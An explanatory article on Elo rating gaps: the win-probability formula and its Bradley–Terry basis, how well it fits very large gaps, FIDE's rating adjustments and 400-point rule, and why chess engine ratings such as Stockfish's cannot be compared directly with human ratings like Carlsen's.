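# Elo rating gaps as a measure of capability differences between people and AI systems

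## What an Elo rating gap says about who will win

An Elo rating is a number that summarises how strong a player is at a game, calculated from the player's wins, draws and losses against other rated players. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, developed the system for the United States Chess Federation in 1959 and 1960. People still use it in chess, and also in other board games, team sports, video games and comparisons of AI systems. A single rating means very little on its own, but a short formula turns the difference between two ratings, called the rating gap, into a forecast of how the two players will do against each other.

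The forecast is an expected score. A chess player gets one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss, so the expected score is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. In a game without draws, it is the probability of winning. Where draws are common, an expected score of 0.75 could mean three wins for every loss, or wins in half the games and draws in the other half. The rating gap alone does not distinguish between these cases.

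### From gap to score and back

Suppose player A's rating is D points above player B's. A's expected score E is then

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If A is rated 200 rating points above B, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is 0.316. Dividing 1 by 1.316 gives 0.76, so A should score about 76 points in 100 games. For B the gap is −200, and the same arithmetic gives 0.24. The two expected scores always add up to 1.

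The formula is easier to read in odds. Dividing A's expected score by B's gives

E / (1 − E) = 10^(D/400)

Adding 400 points to the gap adds 1 to the exponent, which multiplies the odds by ten. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* introduces the system through the rule that a player 400 points ahead should be ten times as likely to win as the opponent.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Odds | Points the weaker player expects from 1,000 games |
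|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 500 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.78 to 1 | 360 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.16 to 1 | 240 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 | 91 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 100 to 1 | 10 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1,000 to 1 | 1 |

When the rating gap grows from 400 points to 800, the stronger player's expected score rises from 90.9% to 99.0%, and the weaker player's falls from about one point in eleven games to one in a hundred. Large gaps therefore differ mainly in how rare upsets are. This makes them hard to measure from head-to-head games, because two players have to meet a great many times to produce even a handful of upsets.

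To go the other way, from a score to a gap, turn the formula around:

D = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E))

A player who scores 60% against an opponent is about 70 points better, one who scores 75% is about 191 points better, and one who scores 90% is about 382 points better. A perfect score doesn't correspond to any finite gap, because the odds are infinite. The conversion table in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the world chess federation, lists a notional 800 points for it. The table's other entries also differ slightly from the figures above (a 400-point gap gives 92%), because they follow the normal curve that Arpad Elo first used.

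### The model behind the formula

Statisticians know the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every player a positive number, the player's strength, and makes the odds that A beats B equal to the ratio of their strengths. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins three games in four:

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If we write each strength as 10^(rating/400) and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength, we get 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), the Elo formula. So an Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a Bradley–Terry strength. Statisticians usually take natural logarithms and leave out the factor of 400, so one of their units equals 400/ln(10), or about 174 Elo points.

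*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen separate arguments that lead to this formula for combining strengths. One of the simplest, which the statistician I. J. Good gave in 1955, assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If A is a 3-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 2-to-1 favourite over C, then A should be a 6-to-1 favourite over C. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each player can have a fixed place on a line, with the distance between two players representing the logarithm of the odds. Real players may not fit the assumption that odds multiply in this way.

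The mathematician Ernst Zermelo first developed the model while working on chess tournaments. Hamilton and his co-authors date his paper to 1928, and *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) dates it to 1929. Few people followed up on it, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952.

In 1959 the president of the United States Chess Federation appointed a committee, chaired by Arpad Elo, to review the federation's ratings. The federation was then using a system by Kenneth Harkness. Elo (1978) points out in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* that the system's main formula could take points from a strong player who had won every game and give points to a weak player who had lost every game. Elo wanted ratings based on probability theory from the start. György Károly and Roger Cook had much the same idea at almost the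 same time, for the chess association of New South Wales. The United States federation adopted Elo's system in 1960, and FIDE followed in 1970.

The number 400 is partly an accident of this history. Players were already used to classes 200 points wide, and Elo kept them. He set 200 points equal to the standard deviation of one player's performances from game to game. On the normal curve, a player rated 200 points higher is then the favourite at odds of 3.17 to 1, which is very close to the square root of ten (3.16). Because of this match, which Elo called fortuitous, 200 points can stand for odds of √10 to 1, and 400 points for 10 to 1, with hardly any change to existing ratings.

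### How players get their ratings

There are two ways to turn results into ratings. Chess federations mostly use the first, which adjusts a player's rating as new results come in:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The K-factor (K) sets the most points a player's rating can change in one game. FIDE uses 40 for newcomers until they have completed 30 games, 20 for players who have never reached 2,400, and 10 for players who have reached it. Most juniors get a higher value.

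When an adult with an established rating of 1,800 plays another rated 2,000, K is 20 for both. The 200-point gap gives the weaker player an expected score of 0.24. If the weaker player wins, the surprise is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, so their rating rises by 20 × 0.76 = 15.2 points, to 1,815.2, and the opponent's falls by the same amount, to 1,984.8. A draw would raise the weaker player's rating by 5.2 points, and a loss, the most likely result, would lower it by 4.8.

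These stakes make a fair bet. The favourite risks 15.2 points to gain 4.8, a ratio of 3.16 to 1, which matches the odds implied by the rating gap. If the 200-point gap is correct, the gains and losses cancel over time. If the two players are in fact equally good, their ratings move towards each other, at first by about five points each per game. When the gap is very large, the favourite gains nothing by winning. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, quotes the chess statistician Jeff Sonas on a grandmaster rated 2,650 who faces a player rated 1,900. With a K of 10, and with FIDE's table rounding the expected score up to 100%, the grandmaster gains no points for a win and loses five for a draw.

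Choosing K is a compromise, because a higher value follows a fast-improving teenager more closely but also lets a lucky weekend distort a veteran's rating. According to an older FIDE handbook page, *Some comments on the Rating system*, a rating turns over in about 75 games when K is 10 and in about 30 when K is 25.

The second way, maximum likelihood, finds the set of ratings that makes all the results together most probable. If there are only two players and A wins 64 games out of 100, the best-fitting gap is 100 points, which predicts 64%. With three players, there may be no ratings that fit every result. Suppose A beats B in 76 games out of 100, B beats C in 76 out of 100, and A beats C in 85 out of 100. The first two results each correspond to a gap of 200 points, which would put A 400 points above C and predict 91 wins for A against C, not 85. The best-fitting gaps are about 173 points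 from A to B and from B to C, which predict 73, 73 and 88 wins. These predictions differ from the individual results but match each player's total. A, for example, won 161 games, and 73 plus 88 is 161. In the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting ratings always make every player's expected number of wins equal the actual number.

With many players, nobody can solve these equations by hand in one go. Zermelo's method was to guess the strengths, recompute each from the results and the current guesses for the opponents, and repeat until the numbers stopped changing. According to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), this has historically been the main way to fit the model, though researchers have since looked for faster methods.

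Elo did something similar with a desk calculator, using 342 games that nine chess masters had played against one another between 1846 and 1862. He started everyone at 500 and repeated the calculation until the ratings began to settle. Howard Staunton had scored 59% in these games and Adolf Anderssen only 51%, but Anderssen was rated 44 points higher because his opponents had been much stronger. Paul Morphy, who had scored 73%, finished 143 points above Anderssen, which gives Morphy an expected score of about 69% against him. Elo warned that sixteen years was too long a span for the ratings to be very precise, since players change in that time.

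In practice, the two methods differ mainly in how they treat old games. A simple maximum-likelihood fit gives every game the same weight, regardless of the order in which they were played, while updating gradually reduces the influence of old results. Updating therefore suits people, who improve and decline. A fixed version of a computer program doesn't change, so there is little reason to discount its earlier games.

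Elo updating and maximum-likelihood fitting are closely related mathematically. As A's rating rises, the logarithm of A's win probability, E, grows at a rate proportional to 1 − E, and the Elo update after A wins is proportional to the same term. Each update is therefore a small step towards the ratings that a maximum-likelihood fit would give. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) also treats the Bradley–Terry and Elo models as very close, with easy updating as Elo's addition.

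### What the number leaves out

A forecast depends only on the gap between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating in the world would change no forecast. The scale therefore has no absolute zero, and a rating of 0 does not mean an absence of skill. Elo compared ratings to temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the differences are meaningful but the starting point is a convention. He set a strong club player at 2,000, following existing custom, and kept the numbers high enough that nobody's rating would fall below zero. He wrote that other numbers would have worked as well.

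A 2,000-rated player is therefore not twice as good as a 1,000-rated one. Elo worked out what ratings would look like on a scale where the ratio between two players' ratings gave the odds between them. A novice rated 1,000 on the ordinary scale would also have 1,000 on this one, but an expert rated 2,000 would have 316,200 and a world champion rated 2,700 would have 17,780,000.

Doubling a rating gap from 200 to 400 points squares the stronger player's odds, from 3.16 to 10, so the logarithm of the odds doubles. The stronger player's expected score rises from 76% to 91%, and another 200 points would raise it only to 97%. Rating points also don't measure amounts of knowledge, calculation or study. A beginner and a grandmaster who each gain 200 points have improved their odds against their former selves by the same factor, but they may have had to do quite different things to get there.

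Finally, ratings are only meaningful within a rating pool, a set of players linked by games, either directly or through shared opponents. If two islands hold separate chess leagues and never play each other, a 1,900 rating on one can't be compared with a 1,900 on the other. Having only a few games between two groups can also be a problem. Hamilton and his co-authors note that a maximum-likelihood fit gives finite gaps only if, however the players are split into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. Otherwise the results are compatible with any gap, however large.

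Elo rating gaps are an appealing way to compare AI systems with humans because they require only a contest and a record of who won, not a definition of intelligence. An exam can't measure improvement beyond full marks, but a player who beats everybody can still meet a stronger opponent. The result is also a probability, in a form that many people know from chess. But rating gaps are very easy to misuse. When Berg wrote, Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, had a FIDE rating of 2,872, and the best chess program in Berg's data had a rating of 3,496. The Elo formula converts that 624-point gap into an expected score of 97% for the program. However, the program earned its rating against other programs and Carlsen earned his against people, so the gap means nothing until somebody links the two rating pools.

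## How far the win-probability formula holds when the gap is large

Even when two players belong to the same rating pool, a 97% forecast for a 624-point gap depends on the exact shape of the curve that turns gaps into expected scores. Most of the evidence for that curve comes from games between fairly well-matched players. Arguments about AI capabilities often rely on gaps of many hundreds of points, where there are few games to check the curve against.

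### Two curves that agree in the middle

The Elo formula uses a logistic curve, whereas Elo started from the normal curve. Since he set the standard deviation of one player's performances at 200 points, the difference between two players' performances has a standard deviation of √(200² + 200²), or about 283 points. The stronger player's expected score is the probability that this difference favours them. A 400-point gap is 400/283 = 1.41 standard deviations, which gives an expected score of 92.1% on the normal curve, compared with 90.9% on the logistic curve.

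Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* treats the normal and logistic curves as alternatives, and notes that the United States Chess Federation switched from the normal curve to the logistic one. The switch made little difference for most purposes, but the curves separate quickly once the rating gap passes 400 points.

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score, normal curve | Weaker player's expected score, logistic curve |
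|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 400 | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| 600 | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| 800 | 0.23% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.020% | 0.32% |
| 1,200 | 0.0011% | 0.10% |

On the logistic curve, every extra 400 points divides the weaker player's odds by ten. On the normal curve, the effect of each extra 400 points grows with the gap. Going from 400 to 800 points divides the weaker player's expected score by about 34, and going from 800 to 1,200 divides it by more than 200. At a gap of 1,200 points, the weaker player is expected to score one point in about 1,000 games on the logistic curve and one in about 90,000 on the normal curve.

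Finding out whether the logistic or the normal curve is right would take a great many games. If the logistic curve is correct, the gap is 1,200 points and there are no draws, the weaker player still has about a 5% chance of losing 3,000 games in a row. A single win would look like strong evidence against the normal curve, but the favourite might have been ill, or somebody might have recorded the result wrongly. If such accidents give the weaker player one win in every 500 games, they cause more upsets than either curve predicts.

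Errors in the ratings also make it harder to tell the two curves apart, because a normal curve with uncertain ratings can give nearly the same expected score as a logistic curve with exact ones. Suppose two players have a rated gap of 800 points, but the true gap is equally likely to be 600 or 1,000. On the normal curve, the weaker player's expected score is then the average of 1.7% and 0.020%, or about 0.86%. That is nearly four times the 0.23% the normal curve gives for an exact gap of 800 points, and close to the logistic curve's 0.99%.

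### What real chess results show

In *The Elo rating system*, Sonas (2011) compared FIDE's table of expected scores with 1.54 million games played between October 2007 and August 2010, almost all the games FIDE rated in that period. The favourites scored less than the table predicted. In 3,180 games with a rating gap of 240 points, they scored about 76% instead of 80%. In 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points, they scored 88.2% instead of 92%, so the weaker players scored about 50% more than expected.

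Sonas found that he could correct most of this by multiplying every gap by five sixths. A player rated 400 points above an opponent was really about 333 points stronger, and FIDE's table gives an expected score of 88% for a gap of that size, which matches the actual games. So the general shape of the curve held up well, but the ratings were too spread out.

At gaps of 700 to 900 points, the favourites typically scored between 98% and 100%. These scores rule out any ceiling near 92%, but they are little help in deciding which curve is right. The logistic curve predicts 98.3%, 99.0% and 99.4% for gaps of 700, 800 and 900 points, without adjusting the gaps. The normal curve predicts 98.0%, 99.1% and 99.6% if the gaps are first reduced by a sixth. Sonas had only 53 games with a gap of exactly 700 points, and predictions this close would be hard to tell apart even with much larger samples.

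An earlier mistake by Sonas shows that fitting a curve to part of a pool can mislead. In 2002 he recommended replacing the curve with a straight line, which would reach 99.67% at a gap of 425 points and have to stop there to avoid passing 100%. In 2011 he traced this result to using only the strongest players. The whole pool showed the familiar S-shape, but the data looked like a straight line when he again left out every game with a player rated below 2,200.

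The ratings later became more spread out than the results justified. *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* (Sonas, 2020) reports on 22,150 games from 2017 to 2019 in which players rated 1,900 to 1,999 met players rated 1,400 to 1,499. For a gap of about 500 points, the Elo formula predicts that the stronger player will score roughly 95%. The stronger players actually scored 86.6%, which corresponds to a gap of 324 points. The discrepancy was largest for gaps of 200 to 400 points and among fairly weak players, and smaller among the highest-rated players.

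Heavy favourites score less than their ratings predict partly because a disproportionate number of them have ratings that are temporarily too high. Regan similarly attributes the shortfall of 200-point favourites, who score under 75%, to uncertainty in the ratings. Sonas adds that FIDE couldn't fix ratings that are too spread out by changing the table of expected scores. If the table gave favourites lower expected scores, they would gain points from the same results, and the ratings would spread out again.

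In March 2024, FIDE instead changed the ratings. According to *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300,000 players*, the adjustment added up to 400 points and affected about 350,000 people rated below 2,000. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the new rating as 0.6 times the old rating plus 800. A player on 1,950 moved to 1,970 and a player on 1,450 moved to 1,670, which cut the gap between them from 500 points to 300, close to the 324 points implied by the actual results. Rating gaps below 2,000 from before and after March 2024 therefore don't mean the same thing, even though both are gaps in FIDE Elo ratings.

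Games between computer programs deviate from the formula in the opposite direction to games between humans. In about 2.1 million games between humans rated 2,000 or more, Berg found that underdogs did somewhat better than predicted. At a gap of about 417 points, favourites fell short of their predicted score by as much as the advantage of playing White, which averaged about four percentage points. In nearly 100,000 games between chess programs rated above 2,900, favourites did better than predicted. Berg's fitted model gives a program rated 3,400 the equivalent of 119 extra points when it plays White against one rated 3,200, and White's usual advantage accounts for only about 39 of them. So no single correction, such as Sonas's five sixths, fits every Elo gap.

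### The 400-point rule

Under regulations in force since 1 October 2025, FIDE treats any gap above 400 points as exactly 400 when it looks up the expected score of a player rated below 2,650 in its table. This keeps the player's expected score between 8% and 92%. For players rated 2,650 or above, FIDE uses the real gap.

Sonas says that FIDE introduced the rule, originally with a limit of 350 points, to encourage grandmasters to enter open tournaments, where they might meet much weaker players. The rule has never been an estimate of how often upsets happen. With a K-factor of 10, it gives a grandmaster at least 0.8 points for every win. FIDE has since changed the wording several times. From January 2022 to February 2024, a player could benefit from the limit only once per tournament. Smerdon (2023), in *Repairing the FIDE Standard Elo rating system*, estimated that about 24,000 players lost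 points because of this restriction, and FIDE dropped it in March 2024.

The 2025 change followed a run of wins by Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, against opponents rated as low as 1,800. He gained nine rating points from them while trying to qualify for the Candidates Tournament. FIDE said the amendment would affect about 70 grandmasters and make their ratings reflect their performance more accurately. TarjeiJS reports in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* that the Polish grandmaster Bartłomiej Macieja objected that the Elo formula underestimates the weaker player at very large gaps. If he is right, top players should expect to lose points against much weaker opponents even when they play normally.

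The limited data give him some support. Sonas told Friedel that players rated 2,600 to 2,799 had scored 192 points in 199 games against opponents rated below 2,000, or 96.5%. The gaps were all more than 600 points, for which FIDE's table gives an expected score of at least 98%. At that rate, a grandmaster would score about 12.5 points in 13 such games. The expected total is 12 with the 400-point limit, so the grandmaster gains five rating points, but without the limit it can be as high as 13, in which case the grandmaster loses five. Sonas suggested that a limit of 500 or 600 points might fit reality better.

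The present rule also uses two different rating gaps for the same game. If a grandmaster rated 2,700 plays an amateur rated 2,000, FIDE expects the grandmaster to score 0.99 and the amateur to score 0.08. These total 1.07 points, although only one point is available. Ratings at the extremes of the FIDE list are partly a product of such rules, so they are not a reliable source of exact probabilities.

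### What an expected score hides about draws

A weaker player with an expected score of 1% might win one game in a hundred, or might never win but draw one in fifty. The difference matters in a contest where only an outright win counts.

A rating formula can handle draws by adding a second number, which measures how evenly matched a game has to be to end in a draw. In the Rao–Kupper model, published in 1967, this number is θ (theta), which is at least 1. If A and B have strengths a and b, then

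P(A wins) = a / (a + θb)

P(B wins) = b / (b + θa)

The remaining probability is the probability of a draw. When θ is 1 there are no draws, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. When θ is 2, two equal players each win a third of their games and draw the other third. If θ is still 2 and A is ten times as strong as B, which corresponds to 400 points, A wins 10/12 of the games (83.3%), B wins 1/21 (4.8%) and they draw the remaining 11.9%.

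Adding draws also changes the expected score a little. With θ equal to 2 and a gap of 800 points, the weaker player wins 0.5% of games and draws 1.5%, for an expected score of 1.2%. That is about a quarter higher than the 0.99% the plain Elo formula gives for the same gap.

Milvang's model of 7.67 million FIDE games from 2016 to 2023 has the same general form, with separate thresholds for White and Black that grow with the players' average rating. Averaged over the two colours, it predicts the following for a 200-point favourite:

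| Players | Favourite wins | Draw | Underdog wins | Favourite's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 against 1,700 | 65% | 21% | 14% | 76% |
| 2,500 against 2,300 | 54% | 37% | 9% | 72% |

The Elo formula gives 76% in both cases. But the stronger pair draws much more often, and its underdog is about a third less likely to actually win. The best chess programs draw so often that the draws limit how large a measured gap can get.

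### How many games it takes to measure a gap

If the curve were known exactly, a measured gap would still be uncertain, because a player's score in a limited number of games depends partly on luck. If p is the stronger player's score as a proportion, the conversion from score to gap becomes, in natural logarithms,

D = 174 × ln(p / (1 − p))

Near a given value of p, a small error in the score changes the gap by 174 / (p(1 − p)) times that error. If there are no draws, the standard error of the score after n games is √(p(1 − p)/n). Multiplying the two gives

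standard error of D = 174 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. A range of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate should contain the true value roughly 95% of the time.

| True gap | Standard error after 100 games | Games needed for a standard error of 35 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 points | 100 |
| 400 | 60 points | about 300 |
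| 800 | 175 points | about 2,550 |
| 1,200 | 550 points | about 25,000 |

The larger figures in the middle column are only rough, because the approximation breaks down when upsets are rare. With a true gap of 800 points and no draws, the stronger player has a 37% chance of winning all 100 games, which would leave the gap without a finite estimate. One loss would give an estimate of 798 points and three losses would give 604, so a difference of two games can change the estimate by almost 200 points.

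Draws make the score less variable, so they reduce the error. The variance of a single game's score is p(1 − p) minus a quarter of the draw rate. For equal players who draw half their games, the standard error after 100 games is about 25 points, compared with 35 if they never drew.

Published Elo ratings don't usually come with an estimate of their error. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, says the Elo system's fundamental weakness is that it treats all ratings as equally precise. His Glicko system also gives each player a ratings deviation, which measures the uncertainty in the rating. If two players' ratings have independent errors of 50 points each, the gap between them has an error of √(50² + 50²), or about 71 points.

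### Reaching a large gap in several steps

The practical way to measure a very large gap is to use players in between. To measure a gap of about 1,200 points between A and D, somebody could use a player B about 400 points below A and a player C about 400 points below B. Each neighboring pair then produces a reasonable number of upsets, and the three measured gaps add up to the distance from A to D.

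Because the errors in the three gaps are independent, the standard error of the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. With 100 games for each pair, each gap has a standard error of 60 points, so the total has a standard error of √3 × 60, or about 105 points. If A and D instead played all 300 games against each other, there would be a 74% chance of no upsets. Reducing the standard error of the 1,200-point total to 35 points would take about 2,700 games across the three pairs, compared with 25,000 between A and D directly.

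Smaller steps reduce the number of games needed only up to a point, because each new pair adds its own error. Six steps of 200 points would need about 4,900 games for the same precision. If the games are shared equally among the pairs, the most efficient step is a little over 400 points.

However, more games won't remove a bias that all the steps share. If ratings are stretched as they were in Sonas's 2011 data, each 400-point step is really about 333 points, and the three together are 1,000, not 1,200. On the logistic curve, the weaker player's expected score is then 0.32% instead of 0.10%. The calculation also assumes additivity, meaning that the gap from A to D equals the sum of the gaps in between. Only games between A and D can test this directly, and they are the hardest to learn from.

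The choice of curve also affects predictions for large gaps. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, each at odds of exactly 10 to 1. The logistic curve converts each result to a gap of 400 points, for a total of 1,200, and predicts that D will win about one in 1,000 games against A. The normal curve converts each result to about 378 points, for a total of 1,133, and predicts about one win in 32,000. Both curves fit the games that were played equally well. The same problem arises when models of weaker AI systems overseeing stronger ones extrapolate to gaps that nobody has tested directly.

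## Putting people and game-playing machines on one scale

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Six games are far too few to establish a rating gap. Deep Blue's 58% score corresponds to a lead of 58 rating points, but with three draws the standard error is about 100 points. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) doesn't take the match as proof that Deep Blue had the higher rating, and dates the point when programs passed the best human players to 2006. That year the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rated chess programs from games against one another, rated the program Rybka 1.2 at 2,902. The highest human rating up to then was Kasparov's 2,851.

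The highest human rating since then is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014, and Rybka's rating was already higher. AI Impacts suspects that Carlsen's record would have been lower without computers, because top players now learn from them. A program from 1957 supposedly had a rating of about 800, roughly a beginner's level, though AI Impacts couldn't find the source of this number. If the number is right, programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human.

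Rybka's rating in 2006 was only 51 points above the human record at the time, and 20 above Carlsen's later record. Both leads are small compared with the uncertainty about how ratings on the Swedish list relate to FIDE ratings. Programs on the Swedish list gained about 47 points a year between 2006 and 2020, so if the list was 100 points too high or too low, the date when programs passed the human record would move by about two years.

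### Why 3,792 minus 2,882 is not the answer

Chess programs, usually called engines, have since become much stronger than Rybka. The strongest is Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers. CCRL (2026), a group of testers, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792 in May 2026 on its blitz list, which draws on nearly two million games between 2,782 programs. Another testing group, CEGT (2025), rated the same version at about 3,683 in September 2025. Banks's *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (18th July)* lists the newer Stockfish 18 at 3,827 in July 2026, but that rating is for Chess324, a form of chess with 324 starting positions.

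Carlsen's rating of 2,882 is 910 points below CCRL's blitz figure for the engine, so under the Elo formula his expected score is one point in about 189 games. It is 801 points below CEGT's figure for the same version of the engine, which gives one point in about 102 games. The two forecasts differ by almost a factor of two.

Neither forecast is reliable, because Carlsen and Stockfish earned their ratings in separate pools. As Regan points out in his University at Buffalo course notes, all the ratings in a pool can be off by the same 200 points without making forecasts within that pool wrong.

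To link two pools, somebody has to find out how far one scale is shifted against the other, and also whether a point is worth the same on both. The Swedish testers concentrated on the shift. They used games between computers and people, and they kept finding that their ratings were too high:

| Year | Reduction of the whole Swedish list |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 49 points, then another 23 |
| 1986 | 17 to 22 |
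| 1987 | about 3 |
| 1988 | about 18 |
| 1989 | about 70 |
| 2000 | 100 |

These reductions add up to about 280 points, more than five times Rybka's lead over Kasparov's record. The engine tester John Kominek quotes them in *Real engine ELO*, a forum discussion started by De Billoëz (2026), and adds that the data linking the list to human ratings were never as good as people would have liked.

Since then the link has become harder to check. A participant in another forum discussion, *CCRL scaling versus human player*, points out that the chess machines of the 1980s and 1990s played in human tournaments more often than today's engines do. xr_a_y opened the discussion by asking strong players to take on engines rated 2,200 to 2,700, to help tie the CCRL list to FIDE's. Engines of that strength make sense because both sides would win some games. Kominek thinks that measuring engines against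 people again would need a sponsor with a lot of prize money.

Even if the human and engine scales were linked accurately at 2,700, the top of the CCRL list would be more than 1,000 points higher, and only games between engines cover that range. Berg's data, described above, suggest that favourites in engine games do better than the Elo formula predicts, whereas human favourites do worse. On that evidence alone, a point on an engine list would represent a larger difference in results than a point on FIDE's list.

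In the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, Kai Laskos had used a rule of thumb that goes the other way. He counted one CCRL point as about 0.70 FIDE points and assumed that the two scales meet at 2,800. Stockfish's 3,792 is 992 points above that level, which converts to 694 FIDE points and a rating of 3,494. Its lead over Carlsen's record shrinks from 910 points to 612, and Carlsen's expected share rises from one point in 189 games to one in 35. The rule dates from the time of Stockfish 7, released in 2016, so it may not suit current lists, but it shows that the estimated gap depends heavily on how many FIDE points a CCRL point is worth.

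Computer Chess Index (2026) provides more recent evidence, though for ratings on Lichess, a large chess website, and not for FIDE's. This project rates engines in controlled matches and also runs some of them as bots on Lichess, so the same programs have ratings on both scales. Three of the bots run Stockfish 18 at different strengths. The strongest and the weakest of them are 2,155 points apart on the project's own blitz scale (3,582 and 1,427) but only 1,296 apart in Lichess blitz (2,981 and 1,685). A straight line through all the bots gives

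Lichess rating ≈ index rating / 1.8225 + 987

so 100 points on the index are worth about 55 on Lichess. The project hasn't adopted this conversion, because conditions on Lichess are very different from those in its matches.

Ratings also depend on the software that calculates them. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Kaufman observes that the CCRL and CEGT lists roughly agree for engines around 3,500, but that CCRL's ratings are perhaps 200 to 250 points higher for engines at the level of strong human amateurs, about 2,100 to 2,400. Kaufman attributes the difference to the two groups' rating programs, BayesElo and Ordo. The gap between a strong amateur and a top engine therefore varies by a couple of hundred points depending on the list, even before any comparison with human games.

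Stockfish is clearly stronger than any human, even on old or cheap hardware, according to its developers. It is unclear whether its lead is nearer 600 FIDE points or 900, and very few ordinary games exist that could settle the question.

### Hardware, time and openings

Unlike a person's rating, an engine's rating belongs to a program running on a particular machine with a particular amount of time. CCRL's blitz games allow two minutes for the whole game plus one second per move, adjusted to the speed of an Intel i7-4770K processor. Engines on the Swedish list had two hours for their first 40 moves, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*.

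De Billoëz started the forum discussion because Stockfish 17.1 had almost 3,800 points on CCRL's blitz list and about 3,600 on its list for longer games, which seemed to mean that at least one of the ratings was wrong. Kominek replied that both could be right, because the two lists are unconnected pools. Engines make more mistakes in fast games, which gives a stronger engine more chances to win, so ratings spread out. To put the two lists on one scale, testers would need to play engines with blitz settings against engines with longer settings, and CCRL hasn't done this. The Swedish testers did something similar whenever they bought faster computers, by playing the old machines against the new ones.

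Matching hardware is difficult even in games between two engines, and harder still between an engine and a human brain. In the finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Stockfish can use up to 512 processor threads, while its usual opponent, Leela Chess Zero, runs on eight graphics cards. Schröder, in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, asks whether that is fair. The answer isn't obvious, because the two programs need different kinds of chip.

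Openings cause another problem, because people memorise long sequences of moves and play better than their ratings suggest until those run out. A comment quoted in lkaufman's *CCRL scaling versus human player* (2019) suggests giving engines an opening book based on games by humans of the relevant rating. De Billoëz would limit engines to roughly a grandmaster's opening knowledge. Existing rating lists do neither. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) describes how the Swedish testers gave Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) a free opening book compiled by another enthusiast when they rated it. With that book, it became the first program on their list to pass 3,600.

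Kominek found that the rating gap between the same chess engines depends on where the pieces start. He compared the ten highest-rated engines in his data with a group of twelve rated about 160 points lower, and calculated the gap between the groups separately for each of the 324 starting positions in Chess324. The gap was 245 points from one position and only 84 from another. The normal starting position of chess gave the third-smallest gap.

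An engine's rating can also change while the engine stays the same. In a response to Banks (2025), *The latest CCRL update (1st August 2025)*, De Billoëz reported that one version of his own engine was losing about five CCRL points every few months. He suspected that new engines at the top were lowering the ratings of those below. Testers recalculate the whole list at each update, so new results anywhere can shift an old rating. The gap between Carlsen's 2014 record and a current engine's rating therefore depends partly on when someone looks up the engine's rating.

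### How draws squeeze the gaps at the top

Stockfish 18 played 27,000 games for one rating list, winning 8,829, drawing 16,773 and losing 1,398, according to Schröder. It won more than six times as often as it lost, but because draws count as half a point, its score was only 63.8%, which corresponds to a gap of 98 Elo points. Without the draws, the gap would be 320 points.

The effect was even stronger on CCRL's blitz list. Stockfish 17.1 drew 74.8% of its 3,086 games and scored 62.2%, so it must have won about 24.8% and lost about 0.4%, or roughly a dozen games. Yet its opponents were rated only 76 points lower on average.

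Suppose that the weaker player never wins but manages to draw a fraction d of the games. The stronger player then scores 1 − d/2, and the gap is

D = 400 × log10((2 − d) / d)

| Share of games drawn | Stronger player's score | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 512 points |
| 25% | 87.5% | 338 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 89 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |

If an opponent can always draw three games out of four, no amount of extra skill will produce a measured gap above 89 points in direct play. The leading engines on CCRL's 2026 blitz list mostly drew between 75% and 90% of their games. In 2016, Stockfish 7 drew 60% of its 310 games on a CCRL list, according to a count in the forum thread *CCRL draw percentage?*. The opponents and conditions differed, so better play may explain only part of the increase.

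Rating lists still show large gaps because they add up many small ones. The older engine Crafty has a CCRL blitz rating of 2,973, 819 points below Stockfish, so it should score less than one point in 100 games against Stockfish. But Peter Berger, another participant in the discussion with De Billoëz, says that when he plays the latest engines against Crafty in slow games from the normal starting position, Crafty always gets at least one draw in about ten games. One draw in ten games is a score of 5%, which corresponds to a gap of about 512 points. The comparison is loose, because Berger played these games for fun and at a slower speed than CCRL's. Still, a gap added up from smaller ones can evidently be much larger than the gap measured in direct games.

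Testers can get around the problem by starting games from lopsided positions, in which one side is close to winning, and letting each engine play both sides. They can then score the two games as a single result, so that an engine wins the pair if it wins with the better side and draws with the worse one. Stockfish's developers report that version 18 gains up to 46 Elo points over version 17, but wins four times as many pairs as it loses. If no pairs were tied, that 4-to-1 ratio would correspond to 241 points.

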